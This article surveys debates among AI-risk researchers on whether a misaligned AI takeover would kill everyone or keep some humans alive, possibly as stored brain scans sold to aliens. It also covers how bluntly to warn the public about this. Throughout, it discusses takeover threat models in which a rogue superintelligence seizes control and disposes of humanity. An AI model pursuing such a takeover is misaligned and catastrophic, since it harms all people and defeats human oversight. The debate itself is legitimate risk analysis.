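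Someone else objected that most people in the discussion were sympathetic to uploading, and that much of the public is not. Many religious people who expect their souls to live on might prefer an ordinary death to becoming a digital copy that an AI sells to an alien zoo. By Greenblatt's definition, they would count as dead even if the buyer treated them well, unless on reflection they came to accept being copied and sold.

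### What to tell the public

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected in 2023 that warning people that AI will kill everyone could mislead them if some might survive. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He agreed with Christiano that near-certain death was the wrong forecast. In his view, telling people they would almost certainly die while believing otherwise could frighten them into worrying more about AI, but it would be deceptive. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

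Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He had given the question limited thought, but he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without everyone's bodies first being destroyed. He classed restoration by aliens with other exotic afterlives. He noted that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He also suspected that people who say they care mainly about their own families would change their minds if they thought about it more.

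He accepted that people shouldn't say humanity will die if they mean it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. After this clarification, Shulman said his remaining objections were about the facts. He expected humanity to keep a small share of the universe's resources, and thought an AI would give up little by not imposing either restriction.

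In the later discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Soares said he was often happy to add that an AI might sell your brain-state to aliens, but not every time. He compared this to telling someone to wear a seatbelt, which doesn't require adding that they might turn out to be immortal. The comparison is reasonable for stored minds, since almost anyone would call the event that produces them lethal, and a rescue afterwards is far from assured. It fails for the living survivors Greenblatt expects, because people in a shelter have not died.

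The argument resumed in 2024 when MIRI announced that it would communicate more bluntly. Greenblatt thought it less than 50% likely that an AI takeover would kill literally everyone. He suggested that MIRI either say misaligned AI would kill "high fractions of humanity" or argue seriously that AIs would keep nobody alive and save only some brain scans for aliens. He did not object to the phrase "killing all of us" if the AI physically killed everyone and sold scans of only a few.

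Gretta Duleba, who worked on the institute's communications, could imagine mentioning the sale of brain scans in longer documents. But she did not expect it to reassure audiences, and she did not want to spend "weirdness points" (the public's limited patience for strange ideas) on explaining it. A critic replied that this conflicted with the institute's promise to stop worrying about looking weird and its reputation for straight talk. The critic also thought that avoiding false statements and omissions that would later surprise the audience was not enough, because a speaker could still choose facts to persuade people rather than inform them.

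Another participant noticed that the two sides were imagining different things when they said an AI might not kill everyone. People close to the institute tended to picture brain-states stored on a hard drive until aliens bought them. Others pictured a violent coup after which the remaining people lived fairly normal lives on Earth. The public would probably find the first much more alarming. The staff member who gave the estimate of less than 1% said the institute would not be comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if its members thought some people were likely to stay biologically alive. Most of the dispute about honesty is therefore about what the AI would keep, and someone who expected only stored minds could use the blunt warning without misleading many people.

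### Whether survival would be better than death

Wei Dai, known for work on cryptography and decision theory, questioned whether survival would be good news. Dai argued that if an AI might devote a trillionth of its concern to protecting weaker beings, it might also devote a trillionth to other human-like desires, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power over them. Dai thought a purely selfish person might do better to be killed along with everyone else and rely on having copies elsewhere in the multiverse. Dai admitted to being very confused about the philosophy involved, but objected when people said that an AI may keep humans alive and were not just as clear about outcomes worse than death.

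Dai was discussing the AI's own desires, but a stored mind also risks being sold to a harmful buyer, and it cannot refuse the sale. Greenblatt's figures include some of this danger because he counts as deaths any drastic alterations that people would consider as bad as death. He noted that living people could also suffer other fates as bad as death or worse, which his figures leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, agreed with Dai that survival was not very reassuring. He put the chance of extinction below 50%, but the chance of something comparably bad above 50%.

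Nobody in these discussions treats possible rescue by aliens as a reason to accept an AI takeover. Greenblatt wrote in 2023 that it "seems totally insane to depend on this", and in 2025 that whether extinction was 10% or 90% likely probably shouldn't change what people do about AI. Christiano considered the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cared about humanity building a flourishing civilization. Soares thought he and Greenblatt agreed on the most important point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans at best in the position of zoo animals.

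One participant in the 2024 discussion was less sure that the loss of the wider future should overshadow everything else, because losing the Earth felt very different to them from losing all the other stars. Another replied that humanity would keep only about one part in 10²³ of the resources it might have used for life and happiness, which seemed to them extremely close to losing everything.
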